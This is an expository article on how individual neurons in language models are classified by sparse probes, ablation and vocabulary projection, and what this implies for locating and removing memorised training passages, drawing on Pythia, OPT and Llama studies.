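# Feature-specific and context-active neurons in language models, and their role in memorisation

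## Neurons, features and memorised text

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the text so far. Even a small model has thousands of neurons, each of which produces a number at every point in the text. Some neurons respond to one thing that a person can recognise, such as a comma or the French language. Others stay active through long stretches of text, or through text of almost every kind. Researchers sort neurons this way to learn what a model computes, but the sorting is also useful for removing memorised text. Language models sometimes reproduce passages of their training data word for word, including private and copyrighted ones. Anyone who wants to remove such a passage from a finished model has to know what else depends on the neurons involved.

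### From tokens to neurons

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vector through a stack of layers. Each layer reads the current vector at a token position, computes something from it, and adds the result back. This running sum, described in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024), is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary.

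Each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier positions. The feed-forward part, or MLP (multi-layer perceptron), works on each position separately, and this is where the neurons are. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, put the MLPs' share of a model's parameters, its learned numbers, at about two thirds. The output of one MLP is a sum over its neurons:

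MLP(h) = Σ a_i(h) v_i

Here h is the residual stream vector at one position, a_i(h) is the activation of neuron i at that position, and v_i is the neuron's output vector. To get the activation, the model takes the dot product of h with a learned input vector w_i, adds a learned offset b_i, and applies a fixed function σ that squashes negative values to roughly zero: a_i(h) = σ(w_i · h + b_i). The activation therefore changes from token to token, while the output vector stays fixed once training ends. Whatever the text, a neuron can only push the stream along one line. (The full version normalises h first and adds a constant bias vector at the end. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) writes out the bias, and gives four times the width of the stream as the typical number of neurons in a layer.)

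Suppose the stream has only two dimensions and currently holds h = (1, 2). The MLP has two neurons, with output vectors v₁ = (1, −1) and v₂ = (0, 4), and at this token their activations are 3 and 0.5. Then

MLP(h) = 3 × (1, −1) + 0.5 × (0, 4) = (3, −3) + (0, 2) = (3, −1)

and the stream becomes (4, 1). If a researcher forces neuron 1 to zero, the MLP adds only (0, 2), the stream becomes (1, 4), and every later layer works from a different vector. This is an ablation, and it is how most of the experiments on memorised text test whether a neuron matters. The example also shows why activation alone is a poor guide to importance. Neuron 2 has a sixth of neuron 1's activation, yet its contribution is nearly half as long, because its output vector is longer.

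*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories (2020)* proposed a still-influential interpretation of this sum. A neuron's input vector acts as a key that matches some pattern in the text, and its output vector is the value stored under that key. Under this interpretation, neurons are the obvious place to look for a memorised passage, though the formula doesn't specify whether each key matches one pattern or many.

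### How many features, and how much text

Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues adopt a working definition of a feature as a property of the input that most people would recognise, but note that the field has not agreed on a definition. A monosemantic neuron fires for exactly one feature, and a polysemantic neuron fires for several unrelated ones. Polysemantic neurons are a consequence of superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has neurons by using overlapping combinations of neurons for different features. Superposition is useful because there are far more phrases worth recognising than there are neurons in a layer.

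The label "feature-specific" refers to how many features activate a neuron, and "context-active" refers to how much text the neuron fires on, where "fires" means that its activation is above zero. A neuron can be either, both or neither.

| | Fires on scattered tokens | Fires through most of a kind of text, or nearly everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| **One feature** | A neuron that fires when the previous token contains a comma | A neuron that fires throughout French text |
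| **Several features, or none that anyone can name** | An early-layer neuron that fires for many unrelated short phrases | An unspecialised neuron whose values form a bell curve over all text |

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) describe the comma neuron in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, where they looked for neurons that recur when the same model is retrained from a different random start. The French neuron and the phrase neuron come from the 2023 study, which located them with sparse probes, simple classifiers limited to a few neurons.

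There is less evidence for unspecialised neurons. The 2024 study found that neurons without a counterpart in the retrained models usually have a bell-shaped distribution of values before the function σ, without the long inactive periods and rare spikes of a specialised neuron. It also found that the recurring, mostly interpretable neurons fire less often than others in their layer. Unspecialised neurons therefore fire more widely by comparison, but no fixed cut-off separates the two kinds. A neuron that nobody can interpret today may still be specialised for a feature that nobody has thought of.

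The French neuron is both feature-specific and context-active because it responds to one recognisable property that holds for whole documents. How widely it seems to fire depends on the text a researcher tests, so it seems to fire constantly in a French novel and almost never in an English corpus. Such a neuron would be active throughout a memorised French passage, but silencing it to remove the passage could damage the rest of the model's French.

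The widely active class has no settled name. The 2023 study calls neurons tied to one kind of text "context neurons", and *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) calls a subset of these "language-specific neurons". The description "context-active" covers all of these and also neurons that fire across many kinds of text.

### What counts as memorised

To test for memorisation, researchers split a training passage into a prefix and a suffix. They give the model the prefix, generate a continuation by taking the most probable token at each step, and compare it with the true suffix. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) used 32 tokens for each part and required an exact match. They call the choice of 32 largely arbitrary, though much later work has kept it.

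Exact matching is a brittle test of memorisation. Duan, Khona and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Latent Memories in Large Language Models*, point out that one inserted or altered token makes a passage count as forgotten. They instead count the insertions, deletions and substitutions that separate the model's continuation from the original over 64 tokens. *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?* (Chang, Thomason and Jia, 2023) also accepts near-copies, but the model must get at least 90% of a 48-token suffix right, and its own continuation must lie within 20 character edits of the original. When Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, re-tested passages from a published list of exactly memorised text, roughly 10–20% failed, though only a small fraction of tokens differed. The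 likely cause was tiny numerical differences in hardware and software.

Reproducing a passage differs from recalling a fact. To name the capital of Ireland, a model needs to produce one word, "Dublin", and Chang and colleagues cite earlier work in which amplifying a few neurons made that word more probable. Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier (2025) argue in *Guess or Recall?* that no single point in the model can store a memorised paragraph, because reproducing it takes dozens of tokens in the right order. A model that completes "on the other" with "hand" has instead learned a common phrase from many documents, and repeating it raises no copyright or privacy concerns.

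A perfect 32-token match with the training data does not always mean that a model has memorised the passage. *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (Prashanth, Deng and colleagues, 2024) divides matching passages by their probable cause. Recited passages have at least six copies in the training data; software licences and Bible verses are typical. Reconstructed passages follow a repeating or counting pattern, which a model can continue without having seen the passage. The rest are classed as recollected, and their share of all matches grows from 4.49% in a 70-million-parameter model to 11.34% in a 12-billion-parameter model.

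Researchers dispute whether recollection is a real category. Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, read through the rare passages that one model had apparently memorised. They classed 54% as filled-in templates and 21% as variants of more common text, and found that the model could already produce some passages before it reached them in training. Dentan and colleagues trained image-style classifiers on the model's attention patterns and found no distinct pattern for recollected passages. A simpler division into guessed, recalled and non-memorised text fitted much better, scoring 89.0% for the worst-classified category against 64.7% for the older scheme. The classifiers used only attention patterns, so they would have missed a difference among neurons.

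Duan and colleagues, by contrast, report that a model memorised complex passages after seeing them only once. Yet their examples include a chat-room bot's stock reply and a blog's legal disclaimer, both of which look like text with close variants elsewhere, and their check for duplicates caught only shared runs of 30 tokens or more. So far, the sceptics seem to have the stronger case. A test set for methods that delete memorised text may therefore contain passages the model would still produce after its memory of them was removed.

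### Why so much of the evidence comes from Pythia

Most developers do not disclose their training data, which makes it impossible to confirm that a model is copying. Biderman and colleagues built the Pythia suite to solve this problem. It has 16 models in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Each size was trained once on the Pile (a public collection of mostly English text) and once on a version with near-duplicates removed. Within each version, every size was trained on the same roughly 300 billion tokens in the same order. The team released 154 checkpoints (saved copies) of each model and a tool that recovers the exact text used in every training step. Researchers can therefore count the copies of a passage, find the step where it first appeared, and compare checkpoints from before and after that step.

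The models are also small enough to search thoroughly. At the typical MLP width, the smallest has about 12,000 neurons and the largest about 737,000.

It is less clear how far the results carry over to current models. Pythia dates from 2023, its largest model is modest by present standards, and Biderman and colleagues prioritised consistency across sizes over performance. Researchers still use it, as Eichin and colleagues did in September 2026, largely because of what is public about it. *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (2026) compared Pythia with several other open families, including OLMo models of up to 32 billion parameters, and found some regularities common to all of them and others specific to one family. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* also reports many language-specific neurons, but none that controls the output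 language by itself.

Individual neurons recur in retrained models much less reliably than classes of neurons do, so a finding about "neuron 6181" describes one trained network. In the 2024 universality study, only 1.26% of the neurons in the 160-million-parameter Pythia passed the test for having a close counterpart in retrained versions of the model.

### Three accounts of where a passage resides

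A memorised passage may have neurons of its own. *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (2023), a study of neural networks in general, concluded that memorisation is located in a few neurons scattered across the layers. In a language model, such neurons would be extremely feature-specific, with a single passage as their feature, and silencing them should remove only that passage. In *Detecting Memorization in Large Language Models*, Slonski (2024) found one neuron in the 1-billion-parameter Pythia that distinguished memorised tokens from new ones with 99% accuracy. This is not evidence for passage-specific neurons, because the same neuron worked across speeches, licences and nursery rhymes, and so cannot be the store for any one of them.

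Memorised passages might instead share neurons with one another. Silencing the neurons behind one passage would then damage other memorised passages while leaving ordinary text mostly intact. Chang and colleagues found part of this pattern. For each passage, they chose 0.5% of the neurons in a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model and removed them. The model lost an average of 57.7% of the passage's memorised tokens, but the chosen neurons also mattered for other memorised passages.

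In the third account, which Huang and colleagues favour, the model rebuilds the passage with the features it uses for language in general, rather than retrieving it from a special store. Only some of the tokens depend on anything particular to the prefix. If so, it may be impossible to delete the passage cleanly. *Reason to Rote* (2025) found something similar in models that had memorised wrong answers to reasoning problems, where the components that did the reasoning appeared to be a subset of those that did the memorising. *Memorization Sinks* (2025) describes a model trained so that repeated text and other text updated separate neurons. This model was worse than a normal one even before anyone removed a neuron, which suggests that some neurons have to learn from both kinds of text.

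The timing of memorisation fits less neatly with the idea that general language machinery rebuilds memorised passages. Eichin and colleagues found that by step 10,000 of 143,000, the 1-billion-parameter Pythia already predicted over 80% of the tokens in passages it would later memorise. Its score on a test of basic grammar was just reaching its first plateau. If general machinery rebuilds these passages, the model was learning the machinery and the passages at the same time. Different parts of a passage may also depend on different mechanisms. An unusual name could depend on a handful of dedicated neurons, while the words around it come from ordinary grammar.

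## How a neuron is classified

Calling a neuron a "French neuron" implies that it fires on French and on little else, and that the model predicts French text worse without it. Researchers test the first claim, about correlation, with a sparse probe and the second, about function, with an ablation. A neuron can easily pass one test and fail the other. Gurnee and colleagues used this procedure to study over 100 features, ranging from programming languages to people's occupations, in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

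### Building the dataset

The procedure starts with text in which each token or passage has a label, such as French or not French. Positive examples are usually easy to find, but negative examples are harder to choose, and they determine how to interpret a good result.

If a researcher looks for a politician neuron using only the names of politicians and of other people, a neuron that fires on all political content, including "The Democratic Party", will look like one. If the negative examples are random tokens, a neuron for people in general will also look like one, because few random tokens are names. The researcher therefore needs hard negatives, which resemble the positive examples in everything except the feature. For two-word phrases such as "prime factors", Gurnee and colleagues collected 2,000 short sequences that ended in the phrase, 4,000 that ended in its first word followed by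 a different one, and 4,000 that ended in its second word preceded by a different one. A neuron that detects only "factors" fails on this dataset because it also fires on the last group.

Hard negatives rule out only the alternative explanations that researchers thought to test. The language dataset came from European Parliament proceedings, and Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that their probes could be detecting a style or topic instead of a language. For the programming languages, they skipped the first 50 tokens of each file because source files often begin with a licence in English.

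### Recording activations

The researcher then runs the text through the model and records every neuron's activation after the function σ. For a two-word phrase, the activation at the last token is enough. For a French passage, nobody knows in advance which tokens a French neuron will fire on, so researchers usually average each neuron's activation over the passage and give the probe the averages.

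Average activations can hide the difference between a neuron that responds to all French text and one that responds only to French nouns. Suppose one neuron has an activation of 0.5 on every French token and 0 on English tokens, while another has an activation of 2 on French nouns and 0 on everything else. If a quarter of the French tokens are nouns, both neurons average 0.5 over a French passage and 0 over an English one, so a probe trained on averages cannot distinguish them. Only the first is context-active, because the second is inactive on three-quarters of the French tokens. Gurnee and colleagues addressed this by recording the activation of each probe-selected neuron at every token.

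### Choosing neurons and training the probe

A k-sparse probe may use at most k neurons from a layer. It is a logistic regression, which multiplies each chosen activation by a learned weight, adds the results and an offset, and converts the sum into a probability that the feature is present:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b + w₁a₁ + … + w_k a_k)))

When k is 1, this amounts to a cut-off on a single neuron's activation.

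Sparse probes are limited to k neurons because a probe with access to a whole layer can add up hundreds of weak clues to detect a feature that no individual neuron represents. When Gurnee and colleagues looked for neurons that respond to false statements, sparse probes did poorly. Accuracy kept improving until the probe had about 1,024 neurons, when it reached 90%. They suspect that even this probe was detecting a general pattern of confusion at an unexpected word rather than falsehood.

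Choosing the k neurons is a search problem. A layer of the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia has 16,384 neurons, which gives about 10¹⁹ possible sets of five. The study used several shortcuts:

- **Mean difference** scores each neuron by its average activation on positive examples minus its average on negative ones, and keeps the k neurons with the largest gaps. (Searches for neurons that separate memorised from new text have used Cohen's d, which divides this gap by the spread of the values.)
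- **Adaptive thresholding** trains a probe on many neurons, keeps those with the largest weights, retrains on the survivors and repeats. Each round starts from the last, so one run gives probes of many sizes. The study used it to go from 256 neurons down to one.
- **Optimal sparse probing** uses an exact optimisation method to find the best set of k neurons for a given training objective, and can prove that no other set does better.

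The proof is limited in practice because, to keep the search manageable, Gurnee and colleagues gave the exact method only the 50 neurons with the largest mean differences and a one-minute time limit, which it often reached. The table compares most of their methods by F1, a score explained below, where 1 is perfect. It includes two other rankings: mutual information, which measures how much a neuron's activation reveals about the label, and the weights of a full-layer probe trained with a penalty that pushes weights towards zero.

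| Selection method | F1 with one neuron | F1 with eight neurons | Running time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random neurons | 0.573 | 0.755 | 0.3 |
| Mean difference | 0.832 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
| Penalised full-layer probe | 0.818 | 0.906 | 7.8 |
| Mutual information | 0.831 | 0.886 | 32.2 |
| Optimal sparse probing | 0.831 | 0.902 | 53.0 |

Subtracting two averages works about as well as the other methods and takes a small fraction of the computation. A bigger concern is that eight randomly chosen neurons score 0.755, so a fairly high score is weak evidence that a probe has found feature-specific neurons.

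### Scoring the probe

The researcher tests the probe on text held back from training. Count the true positives (TP), where the neuron fires and the feature is present, the false positives (FP), where it fires without the feature, and the false negatives (FN), where it misses the feature. Then

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

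Precision is the share of the neuron's firings that occur on the feature, and recall is the share of the feature's occurrences on which the neuron fires. F1 is high only when both precision and recall are high.

A neuron's precision and F1 depend on how common the feature is in the test set. A neuron that fires on 900 of 1,000 French tokens and 100 of 9,000 others has a precision of 900/(900 + 100) = 0.90, and its recall and F1 are also 0.90. In a test set of a million tokens, of which 1% are French, the same neuron firing at the same rates would fire on 9,000 of the 10,000 French tokens and 11,000 of the 990,000 others. Its recall would still be 0.90, but its precision would fall to 9,000/20,000 = 0.45 and its F1 to 0.60.

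F1 scores from different studies are therefore hard to compare. In *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models*, Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues (2023) looked for German neurons in the smallest Pythia model, using one-neuron probes and equal amounts of German and English. On an equal split, the neuron in the example would score 0.94. The problem is worse for a neuron that supposedly detects memorised text, because memorised passages make up very little of ordinary text.

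High recall with low precision suggests either that the neuron is polysemantic or that it responds to something broader than the label, and the scores alone can't settle which. All the two-word-phrase neurons in the 2023 study had higher recall than precision. Low recall with high precision suggests that the neuron responds to something narrower than the label, such as French nouns rather than all French text. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, a neuron chosen for passive verbs fired on all of them, but also on neighbouring prepositions and some past participles. Another, chosen for verbs in general, fired on most verbs but not on passive ones. A model need not use the categories found in grammar books, and neither of these neurons matches one.

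### Looking beyond the dataset

A probe can make a neuron look more specific than it is if the dataset leaves out other inputs that activate the neuron, so the next step is to record the chosen neurons on a much wider corpus. The neurons chosen to detect particular phrases distinguished them almost perfectly from hard negatives, but on wider text they also fired on a huge variety of unrelated phrases. This was true even of the neurons for "social security", which identify that phrase reliably only in combination.

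Inspecting a neuron by reading the 20 or so passages that activate it most can be very misleading. Gurnee and colleagues describe a neuron in layer 1 of the smallest Pythia model that responds to "prime factors" among many other phrases. Across 10 billion tokens, 16 of its top 20 examples were the same fragment of German words that begin with "Schönhe", so anyone who read only that list would have concluded that the neuron detects one German word.

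Averaging a neuron's activation for each token in the vocabulary is more robust than looking only at its extreme activations, because the average also includes moderate ones. This method changed the interpretation of several neurons that the probes had picked for athletes' names. Most turned out to respond to everything about a particular sport, and the ice hockey neuron seemed to respond to Canada.

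Neurons are harder to classify when the feature is rare. One neuron scored above 0.95 at identifying the titles of scientific papers, but titles accounted for less than half of its activations. The rest came from section headings, which were too rare among the randomly sampled negative examples to affect the score.

Random sampling can miss a rare feature. If a feature occurs on one token in ten million, a random sample of a million tokens has about a 90% chance of containing no example, even though Pythia's training data contains roughly 30,000. Six copies of a memorised 64-token passage are rarer still, at about one token in 800 million. A neuron could therefore pass every test for a French neuron and also fire strongly on one memorised English paragraph, and a random sample would be unlikely to reveal this. Gurnee and colleagues recommend reading top examples from kinds of text where the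 feature should not occur, which is a better search but still can't prove that a neuron is monosemantic.

A researcher can also mistake a feature made of parts for one in superposition, because in both cases several neurons together predict the feature well and any single neuron predicts it badly. For example, "athlete" could be the union of separate neurons for footballers, baseball players and so on. A researcher can check for this by testing whether only one of the neurons fires for each athlete. The check fails for an intersection. A model might represent "living female footballer" with one neuron for living people, one for women and one for football, and all of them fire together, as they would in superposition. To tell these cases apart, a researcher has to find out what each neuron does on its own.

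A probe may also miss some neurons that matter. If two neurons carry the same information, a sparse probe needs only one of them. To find them all, the researcher has to remove the neurons already found and search again.

### Ablation

The evidence so far is correlational. To test whether the model uses a neuron, a researcher ablates it by fixing its activation at a constant c, then measures the loss. The loss is the average of −log p over the text, where p is the probability the model gave to the true next token, so a higher loss means worse predictions. Ablation adds (c − a)v to the residual stream, where a is the neuron's normal activation and v is its output vector.

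Zero ablation sets c to 0, while mean ablation sets it to the neuron's average activation over some reference text. The two are nearly the same for a neuron that is usually inactive, but very different for one that is active almost everywhere. If a neuron's activation varies between 4 and 6 and averages 5, mean ablation moves the stream by at most one length of v. Zero ablation moves it by four to six lengths and removes a constant that later layers may rely on. Zero ablation could therefore make such a neuron look vital even if its variation from token to token carries no information. Mean ablation tests only that variation, so it can miss the importance of the constant.

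The effect of mean ablation also depends on which text is used to compute the mean. Quirke and colleagues fixed their German neurons at their average activation on English text. Using the average on German text would have left the neurons more or less active. Similarly, if a neuron is active throughout a memorised passage, fixing it at its average over that passage removes very little.

Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, compared zero and mean ablation with two other methods. Resampling replaces the activation with one from unrelated input, and peak ablation uses the neuron's most common value. When they ablated a random half of the attention units in a 7-billion-parameter model, next-token accuracy fell from 60% to 51% with peak ablation, 50% with mean ablation, 48% with zero ablation and between 18% and 27% with resampling. Each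 method should remove much the same information, so most of the extra damage from resampling probably comes from pushing the residual stream into states that rarely occur in the model. Most attention units have activations centred on zero, so these results may understate the gap between zero and mean ablation for MLP neurons.

If ablating a neuron raises the loss on French text but not on other text, that is good evidence that the model uses the neuron for French. If ablation has no effect, the result is ambiguous. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that predicted a person's gender or occupation, but ablating them one at a time barely affected the model's answers. The model may have worked out the fact earlier, or other neurons may carry the same information. Quirke and colleagues found 229 neurons that reached an F1 above 0.85 for German at some point in training, but ablating most of them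 individually had no noticeable effect. A neuron can evidently detect a feature very well even when the model doesn't rely on it much.

### Direct and indirect effects

A neuron can affect the next token in two ways. Part of the vector it adds to the residual stream remains at the last layer, where it changes the logits (the scores that the model converts into probabilities). The vector also changes the inputs to later neurons and attention heads, which changes their outputs. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) defines a component's direct effect as the change in the model's output when that component is altered and every other component keeps its value. The indirect effect is the change that passes through later components.

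Quirke and colleagues separated the two by running the model twice. To get the direct effect, they ran it normally and saved the activations of all the layers after the neuron. Then they ablated the neuron and ran the model again, with the saved values put back into the later layers so that these could not react. To get the indirect effect, they saved the later activations from a run with the neuron ablated and put those into a run with the neuron intact. If a German neuron raises the logit of "der" by 1 itself and causes a later neuron to raise it by another 2, its direct effect is 1 and its indirect effect is 2. (Measured as changes in loss, the two need not add up exactly, because the conversion from logits to loss is not linear.)

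Researchers can estimate a neuron's direct effect more quickly, without running the model, by a method called direct logit attribution, or reading a neuron through the vocabulary. The unembedding matrix, which turns the final stream into logits, holds one vector u_t for each token t in the vocabulary. Ignoring normalisation, the dot product of u_t and the neuron's output vector v is the change in that token's logit per unit of activation. If v = (1, −1), one unit of activation raises the logit of a token with u = (2, 0) by 2 and lowers the logit of a token with u = (0, 1) by 1.

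Gurnee and colleagues applied this method to neurons that fire on the punctuation at the end of a sentence. As expected, these neurons raised the logits of most capitalised tokens, with "Finally" and "However" near the top. They also raised the logits of a few lower-case tokens, such as "amazon" and "wordpress", which suggests that they also help to complete web addresses after a full stop, a role that recordings of their inputs had not shown.

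Reading a neuron through the vocabulary misses its effects through later layers, so the method is least reliable for neurons early in the model. It can fail even in the last layer, because the model rescales the whole stream by a measure of its size before the unembedding, a step called layer normalisation. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, studied "entropy neurons", whose long output vectors point almost entirely in directions that the unembedding ignores. These neurons appear to have almost no effect when read through the vocabulary, but they make the stream larger, so the normalisation shrinks everything else in it, and therefore the logits. If the two leading tokens have logits of 4 and 2 and the rest are negligible, the first has a probability of 0.88. Halving both logits lowers that probability to 0.73 without changing the ranking.

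To test this explanation, Stolfo and colleagues ablated six entropy neurons and 100 randomly chosen ones in a small GPT-2 model, first normally and then with the scale of the normalisation held fixed. Fixing the scale substantially reduced the effect of ablating the entropy neurons, in some cases removing nearly all of it, but made no significant difference for the random neurons. They also found entropy neurons in two Pythia models. A researcher who relied on the vocabulary alone might delete an entropy neuron, thinking it harmless, and change how confident the model is on every kind of text.

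### Whether single neurons are the right unit

All these tests are based on the assumption that individual neurons are worth labelling. The model applies σ to each neuron separately, so mixing neurons together would change what the layer computes. As Ferrando and colleagues explain, this makes individual neurons more likely to be meaningful than arbitrary directions in the residual stream. But if most features are in superposition, a neuron represents only part of each of many features, and labelling neurons one by one will produce a long list of polysemantic ones.

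This is the argument for sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE is a second network that researchers train to compress and rebuild the first one's activations. It converts a vector x into a longer list of numbers f, most of which must be zero, and then reconstructs x as closely as possible from f. In its standard form

f = g(W(x − b) + c)

where W, b and c are learned and g sets negative values to zero. Because the list can be several times longer than x, each entry can in principle stand for one feature, even where the model packs several into the same neurons. An SAE also needs no labels, so it may turn up features that nobody thought to probe for, though a person or another model still has to work out what each entry means.

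*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, by Aryaman Arora and colleagues, challenges the need for this extra step. They point out that an SAE never reconstructs the activations exactly, and that the part it misses has no interpretation. SAEs can also split one feature over several entries, and applying them throughout a model's training takes a lot of extra computation. They tested whether neurons do any better by comparing the size of circuits. A circuit is a set of components that is enough to produce some behaviour while everything outside it is ablated. If neurons were a poor unit, a circuit made of neurons should need far more parts than one made of SAE features.

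The behaviour was subject–verb agreement: after "The secretaries near the cars", the model should prefer "have" to "has". There were four sentence templates, each with 300 pairs of singular and plural sentences for finding the circuit and 40 for testing it. The score m was the logit of the correct verb form minus the logit of the wrong one. Arora and colleagues mean-ablated everything outside the circuit and computed

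faithfulness = (m(circuit only) − m(nothing)) / (m(whole model) − m(nothing))

where "nothing" means that every component is ablated. They then ablated the circuit instead and computed the same fraction for what was left, which they call completeness. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, slightly confusingly, a completeness of 0. If the whole model scores 5, the ablated model 1, the circuit alone 4.6 and the rest of the model 1.4, faithfulness is 0.9 and completeness is 0.1.

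The main experiments used Meta's Llama 3.1 8B with publicly available SAEs. Some earlier comparisons had treated the coordinates of an MLP's output as its "neurons", but each coordinate is a sum over all the neurons in the layer, and the activation function σ does not act on it separately. Using the neurons' activations instead made the circuits about 100 times smaller, though still somewhat larger than SAE circuits.

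The remaining gap came from the method of choosing the circuit's members. Ablating every neuron in turn is too slow, so researchers estimate each neuron's importance from gradients, which measure how fast the score changes as an activation changes. The standard method, integrated gradients, averages the gradient over several steps (ten in this case) between two values of the activation. Arora and colleagues switched to RelP, which needs only one gradient calculation because it treats the nonlinear parts of the model as multipliers fixed at their current values. With RelP, about 200 neurons (counting the same neuron at two token positions as two) gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, similar to the SAEs. The results were similar on two of Google's Gemma 2 models, and widening the SAEs for the smaller one did not change them significantly.

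In a second experiment, the researchers asked an instruction-tuned version of the Llama model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They traced 257 important neurons and hand-picked 23 that fell into groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Multiplying a group's activations by a constant changed the model's top answer in the expected way for five of the six groups. One neuron in the "say a capital" group could switch the answer from the capital to the state for most of 50 similar questions.

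This is good evidence that researchers can study behaviour at the level of neurons without training an SAE first, but much weaker evidence that the neurons are monosemantic, because each neuron in a small circuit can have several other functions. One neuron in the agreement circuit has negative activations on plural subjects in English and positive ones on what seem to be Spanish and Portuguese forms of "to be able to". Llama's neurons, unlike Pythia's, can take large values of either sign. A memorised passage may also need a larger circuit, or a different one for each token, because it is a long run of particular tokens, whereas agreement is a simple rule with a two-way choice.

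Arora and colleagues also removed 12 neurons by hand from the circuits in the second experiment. These neurons were always active and appeared in the circuit for every dataset, at many token positions, so they seemed to contribute nothing specific to any task. Removing them from the circuit makes sense when the aim is to explain one answer. A search for the neurons behind a memorised passage would probably rank the same kind of neuron highly, but deleting them from the model would be expected to damage its output on other text, because they are not specific to the passage.

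## Neurons that detect particular words and phrases

The simplest feature a neuron can detect is a single token. Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, looked for neurons that do this in OPT, a family of open models from Meta with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. OPT suits this search because its activation function σ sets every negative value to zero, so each neuron is either on or off at a given token and researchers don't have to choose a cut-off.

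### Single-token detectors

Voita and colleagues ran more than 5 million tokens of Wikipedia, Reddit, code and other text through the models and recorded which tokens each neuron fired on. They then counted the fewest different tokens that cover at least 95% of each neuron's firings. For example, if a neuron fires 700 times on "weather", 260 times on "Weather" and 40 times on other words, the first two tokens cover 96% of its 1,000 firings, so its count is 2.

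A token detector had to have a count of five or less. The tokens on which it fired at least 95% of the time, whatever came before them, also had to account for at least 95% of its firings. A low count alone wasn't enough, because a neuron with a low count might fire on "weather" only in forecasts.

In the 66-billion-parameter model, 5,351 neurons passed, well under 1% of the total. Most of them detect variants of one word, such as "title", "Title" and "titles". Each layer has detectors for at most about 1,500 tokens, but the layers cover mostly different tokens, and together they cover over 10,000.

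Voita and colleagues also projected the detectors' output vectors onto the vocabulary. One neuron that detects "weather" raises the logits of "patterns" and "conditions", which often come next, and lowers the logit of "weather" itself. Over 80% of the token detectors suppress the tokens that trigger them. A possible reason is that the residual stream at each position starts out representing the current token but must eventually predict the next one.

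A detector like this does a small part of what reciting a passage requires, since it recognises a piece of text and makes certain continuations more likely. But a neuron that fires on every "weather" can't distinguish between passages that contain the word. Detectors for longer phrases would be more useful, and Voita and colleagues found neurons that detect sequences of three tokens. Their criterion allowed each neuron up to 50 different sequences, so a single detector could still respond to dozens of phrases.

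### Dead and positional neurons

The same study found many neurons that never fired and others that responded to a token's position in the input. Most of its results on model size are trends rather than exact proportions.

| Kind of neuron | Test | Change with model size |
|---|---|---|
| Dead | Never fires on over 20 million tokens | More common in larger models; over 70% of neurons in some layers of the largest |
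| Token-detecting | Up to five tokens account for at least 95% of firings | More common in larger models; 5,351 in the largest |
| Positional | Whether it fires depends strongly on position | Small models mark exact ranges of positions; large models use broader patterns |

The dead neurons are all in the first half of each model. They may be useless, or they may respond to something too rare to appear in the sample. A neuron that fired only on one memorised passage would look dead unless the sample included that passage. Many of the dead neurons could therefore be passage-specific, but their existence is not evidence that any are.

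These proportions may not apply to other model families. The 350-million-parameter OPT model has no dead neurons, and Voita and colleagues attribute this to its design, which normalises the residual stream after each attention and MLP block instead of before.

Positional neurons respond to a token's position in the input, which is evidence against the view that every MLP neuron matches a pattern in the text. In the second layer of the smallest model, ten neurons switch on and off in regular bands that together cover all 2,048 positions, whether the text is an encyclopedia article or computer code. Positional neurons could also mislead researchers searching for memorised text. If a researcher always puts the memorised passage at the start of the input, a neuron that fires on early positions will be active throughout every passage. To rule this out, the researcher has to put the unfamiliar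 comparison text in the same positions.

### Phrases that share neurons

Phrases far outnumber tokens. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion ordered pairs, some of which are phrases and others pieces of a single word. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) cites earlier work that found neurons for "Libertarian", which the model received as "Libert" and "arian". Detokenization is the process of combining such pieces into meaningful units.

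Gurnee and colleagues studied phrase detection with 21 compounds whose meaning differs from that of their parts, including "living room", "side effects" and "social security". Because the neurons they found were polysemantic, they also looked at how several neurons together could identify a phrase.

For "social security", they examined three neurons in the same layer. All three mostly fired more strongly on the phrase than on other pairs containing "social" or "security". But some unrelated phrases activated them even more strongly, so no cut-off on any one neuron would isolate "social security". Adding the three activations separated the phrase almost perfectly from every other combination of tokens they observed. The invented numbers below show how this can happen.

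| Text | Neuron A | Neuron B | Neuron C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "social security" | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| "social media" | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| An unrelated phrase | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Another unrelated phrase | 0 | 2.5 | 2 | 4.5 |

Every neuron in the table fires at least as strongly on some unrelated phrase as on "social security", but their activations sum to more than 5 only on "social security". Later layers can use this sum because the MLP adds the neurons' output vectors in the residual stream. If each output vector has a component of 1 along some direction, "social security" moves the stream 6 units that way, and the other phrases move it at most 4.5. A later neuron that reads this direction with an offset of −5 would fire on "social security" but not on the others.

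The evidence from Pythia is correlational. It shows that the three neurons together identify the phrase, but not that later layers use their sum.

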